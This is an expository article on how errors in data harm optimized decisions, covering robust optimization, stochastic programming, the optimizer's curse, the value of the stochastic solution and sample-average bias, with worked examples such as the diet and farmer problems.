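# Robust optimization and stochastic programming: protecting decisions from errors in their data

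## How an optimal solution comes to depend on errors in its data

Mathematical optimization is the study of choosing the best decision from a set of permitted ones, such as the cheapest delivery schedule that reaches every customer or the lightest bridge that carries its load. A computer program called a solver usually finds this decision using a model. The numbers in the model come from measurements, estimates and forecasts, so many of them are slightly wrong. Stochastic programming, which dates from the 1950s, and robust optimization, which dates from the 1970s, are families of methods for making decisions that still work when the numbers are wrong or not yet known.

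Small errors in the data often do little damage to a decision made by habit, because the decision doesn't depend on them. An optimized decision does depend on the data, including its errors, and this causes harm in two ways. The solver pushes the decision right up to the limits in the model, so a small error in a limit can leave the decision in violation of the true one. The solver also ranks options by their estimated values, so an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too favorable.

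### A small linear program

The diet problem asks for the cheapest set of foods that meets a list of nutritional requirements. It is one of the oldest problems in the field: in 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators put 120 days of labor into a version with 77 unknowns. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* has a version small enough to check by hand. A serving of corn costs 18 cents and supplies 72 calories, a serving of milk costs 23 cents and supplies 121, and a serving of bread costs 5 cents and supplies 65. The shopper needs between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A, and will take at most ten servings of any one food. Writing $x_c$, $x_m$ and $x_b$ for the servings of corn, milk and bread, the core of the problem is

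$$\text{minimize}\quad 0.18\,x_c + 0.23\,x_m + 0.05\,x_b \quad\text{subject to}\quad 72\,x_c + 121\,x_m + 65\,x_b \ge 2000,$$

plus the other limits.

The three servings are the *decision variables*, which the solver sets. The total cost is the *objective*. Each requirement or limit is a *constraint*, and a decision that satisfies all of them is *feasible*. The prices, the calorie counts and the limits are the *parameters*, which the solver takes as given. The problem is a *linear program* because the objective and every constraint use only weighted sums of the decision variables.

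The cheapest menu is ten servings of bread, ten of milk and 1.94 of corn, for 3.15 dollars. Bread is the cheapest source of calories, so the menu includes as much of it as allowed. Milk is the next cheapest, and corn, the most expensive per calorie, fills the remaining gap. The total is exactly 2,000 calories because more corn would only add to the cost.

Now suppose that a serving of bread really supplies 64 calories. The difference between a number used in a model and its true value is a *parameter error*, and this one is about 1.5%. The menu then supplies only 1,990 calories and fails its calorie requirement. Even a much smaller overestimate would make it fail, because the menu has no calories to spare. It does have spare vitamin A, with 5,208 units against a minimum of 5,000, so the model could overstate the vitamin A in milk by about 4% without the menu falling short. That margin is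 a by-product of the milk included for its calories, not a deliberate precaution.

The menu above is the *nominal solution*, which is optimal if the model's numbers are exact. Nominal solutions typically lie on the boundary of several constraints. Ten calories hardly matter in a diet, but the same problem can occur on a much larger scale.

### Constraints that break

NETLIB is a public collection of linear programs used to test solvers. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) prints its constraint 372, which requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like −8.598819 or −84.644257. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that such numbers describe technical processes or forecasts and are accurate to three or four digits at best. They treat one weight, which is exactly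 1, as part of the problem's structure and free of error.

At the nominal solution the weighted sum equals 23.387405 to within the computer's precision, so the constraint has no slack at all. The printed figures also show how it gets there. Eight of the variables in the constraint are nonzero. The one with weight 1 contributes about +104,958, and the other seven together contribute about −104,935:

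$$104{,}958.3 - 104{,}934.9 \approx 23.4.$$

Let each of the seven uncertain weights be wrong by up to 0.1%. If all the errors point the wrong way, the negative part grows by about 105, and 105 is roughly 450% of 23.4. That is the worst case for constraint 372 at an error size of 0.1%. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, an earlier survey, attach the 450% to errors of 0.01%. This must be a slip, since errors of that size can break constraint 372 by at most 45%.)

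Assuming that all seven errors push the constraint toward failure may be too pessimistic, so Ben-Tal and colleagues drew the errors at random 1,000 times, independently and uniformly between −0.1% and +0.1%. Constraint 372 failed in half of the draws, as expected for a constraint with no slack and errors that are as likely to help as to hurt. In 18% of the draws, it failed by more than 150% of the right-hand side. They give the mean violation as 125% of the right-hand side, but the printed coefficients reproduce that figure only as an average over the draws in which the constraint fails. Counting the other draws as zero lowers the mean to about 63%, though a typical failure is still larger than the requirement itself.

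To find out whether PILOT4 is unusual, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 NETLIB problems. NETLIB does not label which coefficients are uncertain, so they treated as exact every coefficient in an equality constraint and every inequality coefficient that is a simple fraction (with a denominator of 100 or less). They treated the rest as uncertain, perturbed them at random by 0.01%, a tenth of the error size used above for constraint 372, and checked whether the nominal solutions still satisfied the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, and in 6 of those 13 it violated at least one by more than 100%. The largest violation, 210,000%, was in PILOT4. It came from a constraint other than number 372, which errors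 of this size can violate by at most 45%.

These percentages measure a shortfall against the right-hand side, which can be tiny beside the quantities that the constraint balances. In constraint 372, the worst shortfall is 450% of 23.4 but only 0.1% of 105,000. Whether that matters in practice depends on what the constraint represents, which cannot be inferred from the coefficients. And 77 of the 90 problems stayed below the 50% mark. The study therefore shows that some nominal solutions collapse at error sizes most users would ignore, but not that they usually do. Nothing in the solver's ordinary output identifies the fragile ones.

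A solution seems to be fragile when large terms nearly cancel, as they do in constraint 372, because a small relative error in a large term then outweighs the small remainder. An antenna design in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey has the same feature. The antenna consists of 40 concentric rings, and the task is to weight each ring's signal so that the antenna is sensitive in one band of directions and nearly insensitive in the others. In the model, the optimal weights leave an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018, compared with a wanted sensitivity of about 1. But no physical device reproduces a weight exactly. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski let each weight miss its target by up to 0.1%, the unwanted sensitivity ranged from 97 to 536 over 100 trials. Errors of 0.1% can produce 536 only if the absolute values of the 40 terms add up to more than half a million in some direction. The terms cancel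 almost perfectly in the model, and because the model doesn't penalize such cancellation, the solver can return weights that depend on it.

The antenna also shows that the error can be in how a solution is carried out rather than in the data. Carrying out a decision $x_j$ with a relative error $\varepsilon$ has the same effect on a constraint as a relative error $\varepsilon$ in the coefficient of $x_j$. Methods that guard against wrong coefficients therefore also guard against inexact execution.

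### Winners that disappoint

Errors in the data can do harm after the solver has chosen a solution, as described so far, but they can also influence which solution it chooses. In the diet problem, a food whose label overstates its calories looks cheaper per calorie than it is. The solver therefore tends to choose such foods and leave out those whose labels understate their calories. As a result, foods with overstated calories make up a larger share of the menu than of the shop's stock.

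Smith and Winkler (2006) isolated this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that a decision maker has three options, all truly worth zero, but has only an estimate of each. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and they are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker overvalues the chosen option by 85% of a standard deviation, even though none of the three estimates is biased.

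The overestimate grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures, in which the best-looking of two such options appears to be worth 0.56 on average, the best of four 1.03, and the best of ten 1.54. Each extra option adds another chance of a large error in its favor, though the growth slows as options are added.

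Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that unbiased estimates never spare the decision maker, whatever the true values are. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $w$ be the winner, the option with the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than $b$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. The truly best option, $b$, does not depend on the estimates, so the error in $\hat v_b$ averages to zero. The overestimate of the winner therefore averages to zero or more.

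Four terms keep the quantities apart. The *reported value* is the value that the model assigns to the solution it has chosen. The *true value* is the value which that solution has, on average, under the real data or distribution. *Disappointment* is the amount by which the true value falls short of the reported value. *Regret* is the amount by which the true value of the chosen solution falls short of the best attainable true value. (When the objective is a cost, the signs turn round, and disappointment means a true cost above the reported one. Usage also varies: Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for what is here disappointment.)

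In the example with three worthless options, the average disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero, because no better choice existed. If the options instead have true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors in the estimates, disappointment and regret are both positive. The highest estimate averages about 1.22. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option's true value averages about 0.68. The average disappointment is therefore 0.54, and the average regret, measured against the best option's value of 1, is 0.32.

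These are easy to mix up. The 2006 paper gave the disappointment in this case as 0.22. In their *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) changed the figure to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation. Comparing the winner's estimate with the true value of the *best* option (1.22 − 1), instead of the winner's own true value, gives the withdrawn figure. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of choosing a winner from randomized experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) define both comparisons and point out that they always differ by the regret, which here is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. They also note that regret depends only on which option wins, not on its estimate. Lowering every estimate by the same amount may therefore remove the disappointment without changing the regret.

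Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, it falls to 0.21. It also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together and favors no plan over the rest. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before comparing the options.

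The same effect has other names in other fields. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list "error maximization", "optimization bias" and the "overfitting" of machine learning. Writers also say that an optimizer *exploits* errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, use the word to mean that the procedure picks decisions whose predicted quality exceeds their true quality. The word does not imply intent. A solver returns the decision with the best computed value and has no information about which values are wrong, so an error that makes a decision look better also makes the solver more likely to choose it.

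Bastani and colleagues wanted to know how often published work is open to this. They collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model from data, use it to optimize a decision, and report the improvement. In 53 of them the improvement was itself a model's prediction, and in 35 of those the model that chose the decision was also the one that graded it. This establishes exposure and not that the reported gains are false. For a sense of the possible size, the same authors simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting that they built so that no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem run from 22% to 75%, so a figure in that range is weak evidence by itself. (The developers of one real matching system have since established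 gains with a method that does not lean on a model's predictions.)

### Four kinds of protection

The responses differ mainly in what the decision maker has to know about the errors. Stochastic programming, which Dantzig and Beale introduced independently in 1955, requires the most knowledge. It treats the uncertain parameters as random, with a known probability distribution, and picks the decision with the best average result. Robust optimization doesn't use probabilities. The decision maker specifies a set of parameter values, and the decision has to satisfy its constraints for every one of them (for the NETLIB problems, this protection worsened the objective value only slightly). Where a rare failure is tolerable, a chance constraint requires only that the decision satisfy its limits with at least a stated probability, say 99%. This again requires a distribution, which can be wrong because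 it comes from data. Distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to a 1958 study of inventory by Herbert Scarf, therefore uses a set of distributions and picks the decision with the best expected result under the worst of them.

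## What it costs to plan for average values

A common shortcut is to replace every uncertain number with its average and solve the problem as if the averages were certain. The resulting plan may be close to the best one or far from it. The loss is the difference between that plan's average result and the best average result, which stochastic programming finds.

### Decide, observe, adjust

A farmer plants before knowing the weather but decides what to sell after the harvest. Many problems divide in this way. Dantzig (1955), in *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, described models in which the planner fixes only the first-stage quantities in advance and chooses the later ones after seeing the uncertain demands. The later choices are called *recourse*. With $x$ for the first-stage decision, $\xi$ for the uncertain data and $y$ for the recourse, a *two-stage stochastic program* is

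$$\min_x\; c^{T}x + \mathbb{E}\,[Q(x,\xi)], \qquad Q(x,\xi) = \min_{y \ge 0}\,\{\,q^{T}y : Wy = h - Tx\,\}.$$

The term $c^Tx$ is the cost of acting now, and $Q$ is the cost of the cheapest adjustment once $\xi$ is known. In the constraint, $h$ is what the outcome requires, $Tx$ is what the first-stage decision contributes toward it, and the recourse $y$ must make up the difference. Any of $q$, $h$ and $T$ may be uncertain, and $x$ usually has constraints of its own. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, or *scenarios*, the problem is one large linear program. It has a separate $y$ for each scenario but only one $x$, because the planner doesn't know the scenario when choosing $x$.

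Beale's paper of the same year took the average-value solution as a first approximation and improved it step by step, according to Madansky's *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming* (1959). Soon after, Dantzig and A. R. Ferguson compared average-value and stochastic plans for an airline with uncertain demand in *The Allocation of Aircraft to Routes*. They found that the stochastic plan took only slightly more computation.

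### The farmer's three kinds of year

Birge and Louveaux (2011), in *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, use a farmer with 500 acres, who also has cattle to feed.

| | Wheat | Corn | Sugar beets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield (tons per acre) | 2.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Planting cost (per acre) | $150 | $230 | $260 |
| Selling price (per ton) | $170 | $150 | $36 up to 6,000 tons, $10 beyond |
| Purchase price (per ton) | $238 | $210 | – |
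| Needed for the cattle (tons) | 200 | 240 | – |

Good, average and bad years are equally likely. All three yields are 20% above average in a good year and 20% below it in a bad one. The acreage is the first-stage decision, and the sales and purchases are the recourse.

At average yields, an acre of beets within the quota earns $20 \times 36 - 260 = 460$ dollars, and an acre of wheat for sale earns $2.5 \times 170 - 150 = 275$. The average-yield plan therefore has 300 acres of beets, just enough to fill the quota. But in a good year those 300 acres produce 7,200 tons, and the 1,200 tons above the quota sell for only $10 each. Beyond 250 acres, an extra acre of beets brings in $240 in a good year, $720 in an average one and $576 in a bad one. The mean is $512, or $252 after planting costs, which is $23 less than an acre of wheat earns. The stochastic plan therefore moves 50 acres from beets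 to wheat and gains $50 \times 23 = 1{,}150$ dollars a year on average.

| | Wheat, corn, beets (acres) | Good year | Average year | Bad year | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-yield plan | 120, 80, 300 | $148,000 | $118,600 | $55,120 | $107,240 |
| Stochastic plan | 170, 80, 250 | $167,000 | $109,350 | $48,820 | $108,390 |
| Perfect foresight | different each year | $167,667 | $118,600 | $59,950 | $115,406 |

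The stochastic plan earns less than the average-yield plan in both average and bad years, so it is not the safer of the two. Its mean profit is higher only because it earns $19,000 more in good years. A two-stage program of this kind maximizes mean profit and gives no special weight to bad outcomes. Planting for bad years alone would raise the profit in those years to $59,950 but lower the mean to $86,600.

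### Two differences and a disappointment

Let $z(x,\xi)$ be the total cost of a first-stage decision $x$ in outcome $\xi$, with the best recourse. Let $\bar\xi$ be the average of $\xi$, and let $\bar x$ be the solution that is optimal for $\bar\xi$. Four values then describe the situation:

$$EV = \min_x z(x,\bar\xi), \quad EEV = \mathbb{E}\,z(\bar x,\xi), \quad RP = \min_x \mathbb{E}\,z(x,\xi), \quad WS = \mathbb{E}\min_x z(x,\xi).$$

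$EV$ is the optimal cost in the average-value model, and $EEV$ is the average cost of using that model's solution when the data vary. $RP$, for "recourse problem", is the optimal average cost in the stochastic model. $WS$, for "wait and see", is the average cost under perfect foresight. The *value of the stochastic solution* is $VSS = EEV - RP$, and the *expected value of perfect information* is $EVPI = RP - WS$. When the objective is a profit, both subtractions are reversed.

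For the farmer, VSS is $1,150 and EVPI is about $7,016, which is the most that a perfect forecast would be worth each year. VSS is also the regret of the average-yield plan, if "attainable" means attainable without foresight. The disappointment is much larger. The average-value model reports a profit of $118,600 and its plan earns $107,240, a shortfall of $11,360:

$$11{,}360 = 1{,}150 + 7{,}016 + 3{,}194.$$

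A better plan would recover the first amount, and a perfect forecast would recover the second. Nothing would recover the last $3,194, because even with foresight the farmer would earn only $115,406 on average. With foresight, a good year adds $49,067 to the profit of an average year and a bad year subtracts $58,650, so the average profit is below the profit at average yields. Unlike the disappointments that Smith and Winkler studied, this one doesn't require any parameter error, since the farmer's average yields are exactly right. A planner who saw only the shortfall of $11,360 might blame the plan for all of it, though a better plan would have avoided only about a tenth.

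### How the measures are related

For any stochastic program with costs,

$$WS \le RP \le EEV.$$

The left inequality holds because a decision made for each outcome separately costs no more than a single decision made for all of them. The right one holds because $RP$ is the lowest average cost of any single decision. Therefore, neither VSS nor EVPI can be negative.

A further inequality, $EV \le WS$, holds if only the requirements $h$ are uncertain. The optimal cost is then a convex function of $h$, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. In that case $EEV - EV$, the disappointment, is an upper bound on both VSS and EVPI. Birge and Louveaux also state this for an uncertain $T$, but there it can fail. Suppose that a farmer has room for one of two crops, that each year one of them yields three tons and the other one ton, with equal chances, and that both sell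 for $1,000 a ton. The average-value model reports $2,000, and its plan earns $2,000 on average, so there is no disappointment. Foresight would earn $3,000, so EVPI is $1,000. (In the 500-acre example the yields also enter through $T$, so nothing guarantees the inequality there, although it holds.)

VSS can be large even when EVPI is zero. Suppose the wind in a harbor blows equally often from the north and from the south. The average wind is zero, so a plan based on it would leave a boat unanchored, and the boat would be lost in either wind. Knowing the wind's direction would not change the right decision, which is to anchor. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response Resource Allocation in the Arctic* (2025) gives a similar example, using a score where higher is better. The stochastic plan and perfect foresight both score 1.99, while the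 average-value plan scores 1.47, an avoidable loss of 0.52. That loss is larger than the plan's 0.32 shortfall from the 1.79 that the average-value model predicted.

The reverse can also happen. Madansky's example is a factory that ships items for $1 each to meet a demand that is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 120, and buys any shortfall locally for $2 each. Shipping the average demand of 95 is optimal, at an average cost of $107.50, so VSS is zero. With foresight the cost would be $95, so EVPI is $12.50. (Madansky's factory has only 100 items in stock. Enforcing that limit, which this calculation ignores, reduces EVPI to $8.50.)

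The average works here because an item too many and an item too few both waste a dollar. The newsvendor problem, which Birge and Louveaux also treat, shows what happens when the two mistakes have different costs. A vendor buys papers at $c$, sells them at $p$ and returns unsold ones at $r$. If $F(x)$ is the probability that demand is at most $x$, the best order satisfies

$$F(x^*) = \frac{p-c}{p-r}.$$

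With $c=10$, $p=25$, $r=5$ and demand uniform between 50 and 150, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the best order is 125 papers, which earns 1,312.50 on average. Ordering 100, the average demand, earns 1,250. The larger order is better because a missed sale costs the vendor 15 and an unsold paper only 5.

More uncertainty does not always increase the value of the stochastic solution (VSS). In one of Birge and Louveaux's small examples, a change of distribution more than doubles the variance without changing the mean. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) triples, while VSS falls from 1 to 0.

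Calculating VSS exactly requires solving the stochastic program, which planning for average values avoids. In 1982 Birge therefore derived bounds on VSS from smaller problems with only two scenarios each. They are useful when the average-value plan leaves no feasible recourse in some scenario, a possibility that Dantzig's models excluded by assumption. Birge and Louveaux give the example of an investor who buys capacity before knowing demand and must later serve at least 80% of that demand. Capacity planned for average demand can't meet this requirement when demand is highest, so $EEV$ is infinite and the basic inequalities give only a lower bound of 9.2 on $RP$. Pairing the highest-demand scenario with each of the other three gives lower and upper bounds on $RP$ that both equal 30.94.

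### What an average-value plan may get right

A large VSS shows that the average-value plan is poor, but not what is wrong with it. Maggioni and Wallace (2012), in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, asked whether such a plan might still contain useful information. In the *skeleton* test, the solver excludes whatever the average-value plan leaves out and chooses all other amounts again. If the result costs no more than the stochastic optimum, the plan included the right items but in the wrong amounts. In the *upgrade* test, the solver may add to the plan but not reduce it. If the result costs no more than the optimum, the plan was only too small. The extra cost in either test lies between zero and VSS.

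| Problem (amounts in euros) | VSS | Extra cost in the skeleton test | Extra cost in the upgrade test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks for cement clinker | 57,484 | 23,910 | 0 |
| Furniture production | 277 | 0 | 277 |
| Power generation | 12,400 | 12,400 | 0 |

(For the trucks, Maggioni and Wallace print a VSS of 57,384, but the two costs that they subtract differ by 57,484.)

In the clinker problem, a cement producer books trucks before knowing the demand or the suppliers' capacities. The average-value plan books 736 trucks from the two cheapest suppliers, whereas the stochastic plan books 1,080 from three. Adding trucks to the average-value plan recovers the whole loss, but only if the producer may also use the third supplier. In the power problem, the average-value plan keeps four generators running where the stochastic plan keeps seven, and restarting the others later is expensive. In the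 furniture problem, the average-value plan correctly makes desks and tables but no chairs, but it makes 150 desks instead of 50, so adding to it can't help. As with the newsvendor, the average-value plan errs in the more expensive direction, with too little capacity in the clinker and power problems and too much stock in the furniture problem.

These problems are small. Larger ones may be too hard to solve, and Maggioni and Wallace describe the extension to them as heuristic. VSS also depends on the numbers used in each problem. In a fourth case, a search for a moving user in a wireless network, VSS was zero with the original costs, so Maggioni and Wallace switched to costs that made later corrections more expensive. With the new costs, the average-value plan's search area was in nearly the right place but too small.

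Maggioni and Wallace say the VSS is usually large, but results from recent applications are more mixed. In *Operating room planning with pooling downstream beds among specialties* (2026), the stochastic plan improves the objective by 17.43% on average. In *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026), planning for average loads gives the same power network as the stochastic program in seven of twelve cases, and the differences in the other five are negligible. A low VSS may be due to a lack of alternatives. *Charging station location planning for electric trucks under demand and grid uncertainty* (2026) reports a VSS below 1% in its smallest instances, where traffic follows so few corridors that both plans choose similar sites.

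### The distribution is taken as known

The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) measures how much worse a plan performs on average when it ignores variability, assuming the distribution is known. It doesn't include the loss from using a wrong distribution, but *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) points out that a plan based on an estimated distribution inherits the errors in the estimate.

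Birge and Louveaux also solve a version of the farmer's problem in which the three yields vary independently, each uniformly between 20% below and 20% above the same average as before. The best plan then has about 136 acres of wheat, 85 of corn and 279 of beets. Their formulas imply a VSS of about $1,157, almost the same as with three kinds of year. But if the farmer plants for the three kinds of year and the yields actually vary independently, the stochastic plan of 170, 80 and 250 acres earns $108,630 on average, while the plan for average yields earns $110,080. With the wrong distribution, the stochastic plan therefore earns $1,450 less than the plan for average yields, a loss larger than the $1,150 it was supposed to gain.

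Planners can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the gain from a stochastic model without knowing the distribution. *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs with Cost Uncertainty* (2012) does this for problems in which only the objective is uncertain. For three airline fleets, it finds that using the full stochastic model would raise expected profit by at most 7% over the average-value plan.

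## Why optimizing over a sample gives over-optimistic results

The farmer in the previous section knew how likely each kind of year was, but most planners have only a record of past years. Even a planner who knows the distribution may be unable to use all of it, because the number of scenarios multiplies with every uncertain quantity. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, tested their methods on a telecommunications network with 86 uncertain quantities and about $10^{70}$ scenarios. Planners in both situations usually work with a sample.

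*Sample average approximation* (SAA) replaces an expectation with an average over a sample and then optimizes that average. Let $g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,z(x,\xi)$ be the true average cost of a decision $x$, and let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ be independent draws from the distribution. Instead of minimizing $g$, SAA solves

$$\min_x\; \hat g_n(x), \qquad \hat g_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x,\xi_i).$$

For a decision fixed in advance, $\hat g_n(x)$ is right on average. But SAA returns the decision with the lowest sample average, and that average is often low partly by luck.

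### Two theorems about the sampled optimum

Let $g^*$ be the lowest true average cost, let $x^*$ be a decision that attains it, and let $\hat g_n^*$ be the lowest sample average. The first theorem of Mak and colleagues is that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat g_n^* \le g^*.$$

In any sample, the lowest average is no higher than the average at $x^*$, so $\hat g_n^* \le \hat g_n(x^*)$. Since $x^*$ doesn't depend on the sample, the right-hand side has expected value $g^*$, and taking expectations on both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat g_n^*] \le g^*$. The argument doesn't require convexity, so it also holds when decisions must be whole numbers or costs are not convex.

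The second theorem is that the bound tightens as the sample grows: $\mathbb{E}\,\hat g_n^* \le \mathbb{E}\,\hat g_{n+1}^*$. Take $n+1$ observations and leave out each one in turn, which gives $n+1$ smaller samples. Write $\hat g^{(-i)}$ for the sample average without observation $i$. The average over the full sample is the average of these smaller averages, so

$$\min_x \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \hat g^{(-i)}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \min_x \hat g^{(-i)}(x).$$

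The left side uses a single decision for all the smaller samples, while the right side uses the best decision for each one, which cannot raise the cost. The left side is $\hat g_{n+1}^*$, and every minimum on the right has expected value $\mathbb{E}\,\hat g_n^*$.

With a sample of one, SAA finds the decision that would be best if that single outcome were known in advance. $\mathbb{E}\,\hat g_1^*$ is therefore the wait-and-see cost $WS$ from the previous section, and the first theorem reduces to $WS \le RP$. The difference $RP - WS$ is both the expected value of perfect information and the optimism bias of a sample of one.

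### The reported, best and true costs

If $\hat x_n$ is the decision that SAA returns, three costs matter, and on average they come in this order:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat g_n^* \;\le\; g^* \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,g(\hat x_n).$$

The first is the reported value, the second is the best attainable cost, and the third is the true value of the chosen solution. The gap between the first two is the bias of the sampled optimum, and the gap between the last two is the regret. The disappointment is the sum of these two gaps.

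Suppose that the farmer doesn't know that good, average and bad years are equally likely, and plans for the years in a short record as if no others could occur. These are the averages over all possible records. (The objective is a profit, so the reported value is now the highest of the three.)

| Years on record | Reported profit | True profit of the plan | Bias | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
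| 1 | $115,406 | $100,508 | $7,016 | $7,882 | $14,898 |
| 2 | $112,596 | $105,445 | $4,206 | $2,945 | $7,151 |
| Distribution known | $108,390 | $108,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorems are about averages over samples, so the reported profit from an individual record can still be too low. From one good year and one average year, the farmer derives exactly the stochastic plan, so the regret is zero, but the reported profit is $138,175 while the plan earns $108,390 on average. From one average year and one bad year, however, the farmer gets a plan with a reported profit of $87,150 that earns $107,100 on average.

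### How fast the bias shrinks

Suppose that several options have the same true value, so the regret is zero whichever one is chosen. The decision maker estimates each value from $n$ observations with a standard deviation of 1, which gives each estimate a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. The average overstatements from the first section then shrink to $0.85/\sqrt n$ for three options and $1.54/\sqrt n$ for ten. For 100 options, the overstatement is $2.51/\sqrt n$. With 25 observations per option, these are 0.17, 0.31 and 0.50. Reducing the overstatement to 0.1 takes about 72 observations per option with three options and about 630 with 100.

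The bias shrinks faster as observations are added if one option is truly best. Suppose three options are worth −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and each observation has a standard deviation of 1. The gap between neighboring options is then 0.2 standard errors with one observation per option, 1 with 25 and 2 with 100. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures cover all three cases.

| Observations per option | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment | Regret | Disappointment if all three are equal |
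|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.085 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the disappointment to a tenth if the options are equal, but to a fortieth if they differ.

Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, gives the general rule behind this. If $S^*$ is the set of optimal decisions, then under mild conditions

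$$\sqrt n\,\bigl(g^* - \mathbb{E}\,\hat g_n^*\bigr) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x\in S^*} Y(x)\Bigr],$$

where each $Y(x)$ is a normally distributed error with mean zero. The largest of several such errors is usually positive on average, so with several optimal decisions the bias shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A single error averages zero, so with a unique optimum the bias shrinks faster than that. Decisions that are only nearly optimal can make the bias large too, as Shapiro points out, because a sample of practical size may not separate them from the best one.

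The newsvendor problem is an example with a unique optimum where the bias is known exactly. For demand that is uniform between 0 and 1, Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, quote a bias of $\gamma(1-\gamma)/(2(n+1))$, where $\gamma$ is the previous section's ratio $(p-c)/(p-r)$. (They print the bias with the opposite sign.) For that section's vendor, $\gamma$ is 0.75 and the bias is $187.5/(n+1)$. With 20 days of sales on record, the bias is 8.9, compared with a best attainable profit of 1,312.50. Adding the regret of about 10.6 gives a disappointment of about 19.5. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan note that in other problems the bias can shrink like $n^{-p}$ for any $p$ of at least one half.

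In another of their newsvendor examples, demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and every order from 2 to 3 is optimal, with a profit of 1.50. In one run with samples of 10, 30, 90 and 270, SAA chose 2, 3, 3 and 2. All four orders are optimal, but the reported profits were 2.00, 2.50, 1.67 and 1.35. In linear programs with finitely many scenarios, SAA typically finds an optimal decision before its reported value is accurate, because the chance of missing the optimal set falls exponentially with the sample size, while the reported value converges much more slowly.

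### Fresh data

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the chosen decision on observations that were not used to choose it. The decision does not depend on those observations, so its average result on them is an unbiased estimate of its true value. The planner needs either a simulator to generate more observations or held-out data, which leaves less data for making the decision. This method cannot estimate regret, because $g^*$ remains unknown.

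Fresh data help only if they show what the new decision would have achieved. A record of demand shows this for any order size, but a record of refugees' placements shows only how each person fared in one city. Many analysts fill in the missing outcomes with a predictive model, then evaluate the decision with a second model trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues show that the reported gain can still be arbitrarily far from the truth, even if the models are accurate on past data and the past assignments were random. This is because the two models can share a bias that comes from the method and not from the noise. For example, many methods pull estimates toward zero where data are scarce, so both models can predict almost no harm from a placement that is harmful but was rarely tried.

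*Inverse probability weighting* is an alternative that avoids such models. It uses only the past cases in which the old decision matched the new one, and gives more weight to those in which the match was unlikely. The analyst has to know the probabilities of the old decisions, and the estimates are noisy when there are many options.

Doubly robust estimation, a hybrid method, starts from a model's predictions and adds a weighted average of its errors on the real outcomes. A common way to try to remove the optimism from this estimate is to refit the outcome model on held-out data while keeping the policy that the optimizer chose on the full data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that this made the bias worse. The optimizer had selected people whose outcomes looked good partly by luck. A model fitted to those same outcomes also fits some of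 that luck, so its errors on those people are small. When the model is fitted to other data instead, the luck remains in its errors, and the correction adds it back to the estimate. Splitting the data works only if the policy is also chosen on data separate from the data used to evaluate it.

### Intervals for the regret

The first theorem supplies what test data lack, a lower bound on $g^*$. To assess a candidate decision $\hat x$, Mak and colleagues draw a new sample, solve its SAA problem and compute

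$$G_n = \hat g_n(\hat x) - \hat g_n^*.$$

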